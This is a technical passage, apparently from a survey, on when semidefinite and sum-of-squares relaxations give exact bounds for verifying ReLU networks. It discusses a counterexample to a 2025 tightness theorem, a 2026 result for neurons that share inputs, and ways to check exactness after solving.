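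because x̂ ≥ 0, e·p ≤ e·q and p·q ≥ |q|². So no allowed p is closer to x̂e than q itself. The possible output vectors are then those with |q − x̂e| ≤ r and e·q ≥ 0, and the largest and smallest values of e·q occur on the line through e.

This condition excludes intervals that lie mostly on the inactive side, and some of them do give loose bounds. If the input lies between −2 and 0, the output is always 0. But (x + 1)² ≤ 1 on this interval, so the identity above proves only z ≤ 1/4, and no other multipliers do better. More generally, if x ranges from −L to U with L > U, the distance formula from the two-layer example shows that the upper bound is exact if U ≥ L/3. Otherwise it is

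> (L + U)²/(8(L − U)).

The condition on the centre is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The lower bound on z is exact for every interval, so the relaxation can be exact for one objective and loose for another, even for the same neuron and inputs.

In the second case, the layer can have any number of neurons and any weights and biases, and the input set is a ball, which Azuma and colleagues call an ellipsoid. They state that the relaxation has a rank-one solution wherever the ball is centred, but the interval from −2 to 0, a one-dimensional ball, is a counterexample.

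The error is in the step that removes the perpendicular components. The proof writes the best input vectors as linear combinations of e and the output vectors, with coefficients that depend on the output vectors. It then replaces each output vector with its component along e but keeps the old coefficients. In the counterexample, the optimal vectors are q = (1/4, √3/4) and p = −e + 2q. Replacing q with e/4 turns p into −e/2. Then |q|² = 1/16 but p·q = −1/8, so the new vectors violate the ReLU constraint.

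The theorem would still be false with the condition on the centre added. The two-neuron network from the previous section has no biases, so both neurons satisfy the condition on the unit ball around 0. The network's largest output on that ball is 1, but the relaxation gives √(9/8), the same value as for the Lipschitz constant. The complex input that attained this value there also attains it here, with its phase chosen so that the sum of the two output vectors points along e. This input also satisfies the pair constraint, so including that constraint does not lower the value.

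In the third case, the inputs lie in a box, with a separate interval for each coordinate. The proof assumes that the weight matrix is the identity, and rescaling the inputs extends the result to other diagonal matrices. The problem then splits into independent one-neuron problems, so the condition on the centre must hold for every neuron. The theorem excludes any neuron that combines two inputs and any box whose centre leaves a neuron inactive. In a trained network, almost every neuron combines inputs, and an ordinary image leaves many neurons inactive. All that remains of the 2025 results is therefore a theorem about one neuron and its direct extension to several neurons that do not interact.

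### Two neurons that share inputs

In July 2026, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita allowed a limited interaction in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, which considers one hidden layer over a box of inputs. They first remove every neuron whose weighted sum has the same sign throughout the box, since its output is either zero or a linear function of the inputs. The remaining neurons are called undecided. The input-sharing graph has an edge between two undecided neurons if they have an input in common.

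Their theorem requires each undecided neuron to share inputs with at most one other. For each pair that does share inputs, there are two further conditions:

- the weights of the two neurons on the shared inputs are proportional, so that the shared inputs affect both neurons through a single number;
- whatever the values of the shared inputs, each neuron's private inputs can still make its weighted sum either positive or negative.

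For example, let the inputs a, b and s range over [−1, 1], and let the two sums be 2a + s and 2b − s. The shared input s contributes at most 1 in either direction, and the private inputs a and b each contribute up to 2, so both conditions hold. The conditions fail for two neurons with the same inputs, because neither has a private input. In a fully connected layer, any three undecided neurons violate the sharing condition. The theorem also restricts the objective.

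The relaxation in this theorem is stronger than the S-procedure. It multiplies the inequalities by sums of squares of polynomials and the equalities by arbitrary polynomials, whereas the S-procedure uses only constant multipliers. Every term in the certificate has degree at most four. The polynomials for each neuron or pair involve only its own variables, which keeps the search small. With such multipliers, one can also multiply constraints together.

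The proof builds on the one-neuron results of 2025, which Azuma and colleagues now list without the condition on the centre. With constant multipliers, exactness can fail without that condition. For example, an undecided neuron whose sum ranges from −4 to 1 has a largest output of 1, but the best upper bound from constant multipliers is 25/24. The theorem can cover such neurons only if the higher-degree multipliers close this gap.

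The 2026 theorem still covers only networks with one hidden layer. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 seems to prove exactness for a broad class of deeper networks, although one could easily exist in literature that uses different terminology.

### Checking exactness after solving

When no theorem applies, one can solve the relaxation and test whether it was exact. The simplest test is to take an input from the solution, run the network on it, and compare the outcome with the proven bound. If the input satisfies the constraints and attains the bound, the relaxation was exact for that problem, and the input is a worst case. In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.75, the solution gives the input −1/8. The ReLU maps it to 0, which is not within 0.75 of the target, so the test fails.

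In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) build such a check into a robustness test for networks with one hidden layer. They bound the length of the largest output change when the input moves by at most ε from a given point. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the length of the output change. So if the largest change is at most 1/√2 times the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, no input within ε of that point changes the label.

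Their relaxation has more constraints than the basic DeepSDP test. For each neuron, z and z − v are nonnegative, so the product of any two such quantities is also nonnegative, even when they come from different neurons. They assign a nonnegative multiplier to each of these products, in addition to the multipliers for the equalities z(z − v) = 0. These multipliers include all those used in DeepSDP, including those for its pair constraints. They also include one for z₁z₂ ≥ 0, the constraint missing in the previous section.

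After solving the relaxation, Ebihara and colleagues test a rank condition on the optimal matrix. If the condition holds, the bound is exact and the matrix yields the worst-case input. The simplest case is a rank-one matrix whose entries are the pairwise products of 1, an input and the layer's true outputs for that input.

These semidefinite programs become too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs. Ebihara and colleagues therefore construct a smaller network that computes the same outputs throughout a neighbourhood of the given input. An exact bound for the smaller network is also exact for the original if the ball of allowed inputs lies inside that neighbourhood. They illustrate the method on an MNIST classifier.

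Zhang built the check into the solver for his convolutional network. His algorithm gives each variable only two components, one along e and one perpendicular to it, and minimises over both by local search. If it reaches a local minimum that meets the usual first- and second-order conditions and the input has no perpendicular component, a theorem of Burer and Monteiro guarantees that the solution is optimal for the full relaxation, which is therefore exact. The search can also stop at a poor local minimum with a nonzero perpendicular component, which leaves open whether the relaxation is exact. In his experience, though, the search succeeded whenever the relaxation was exact.

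The relaxation can be exact even when the solver returns a matrix of rank higher than one. For example, the maximum of x² subject to x² ≤ 1 is 1, and so is the relaxed maximum, but both x = 1 and x = −1 attain it. An interior-point solver typically returns the average of the two corresponding rank-one matrices, which has the value 1 for x² and 0 for x, and therefore rank two. Reading the input from this matrix gives x = 0, the worst possible choice. Adding a small linear term to the objective breaks the tie, so the solver returns a matrix of rank one.
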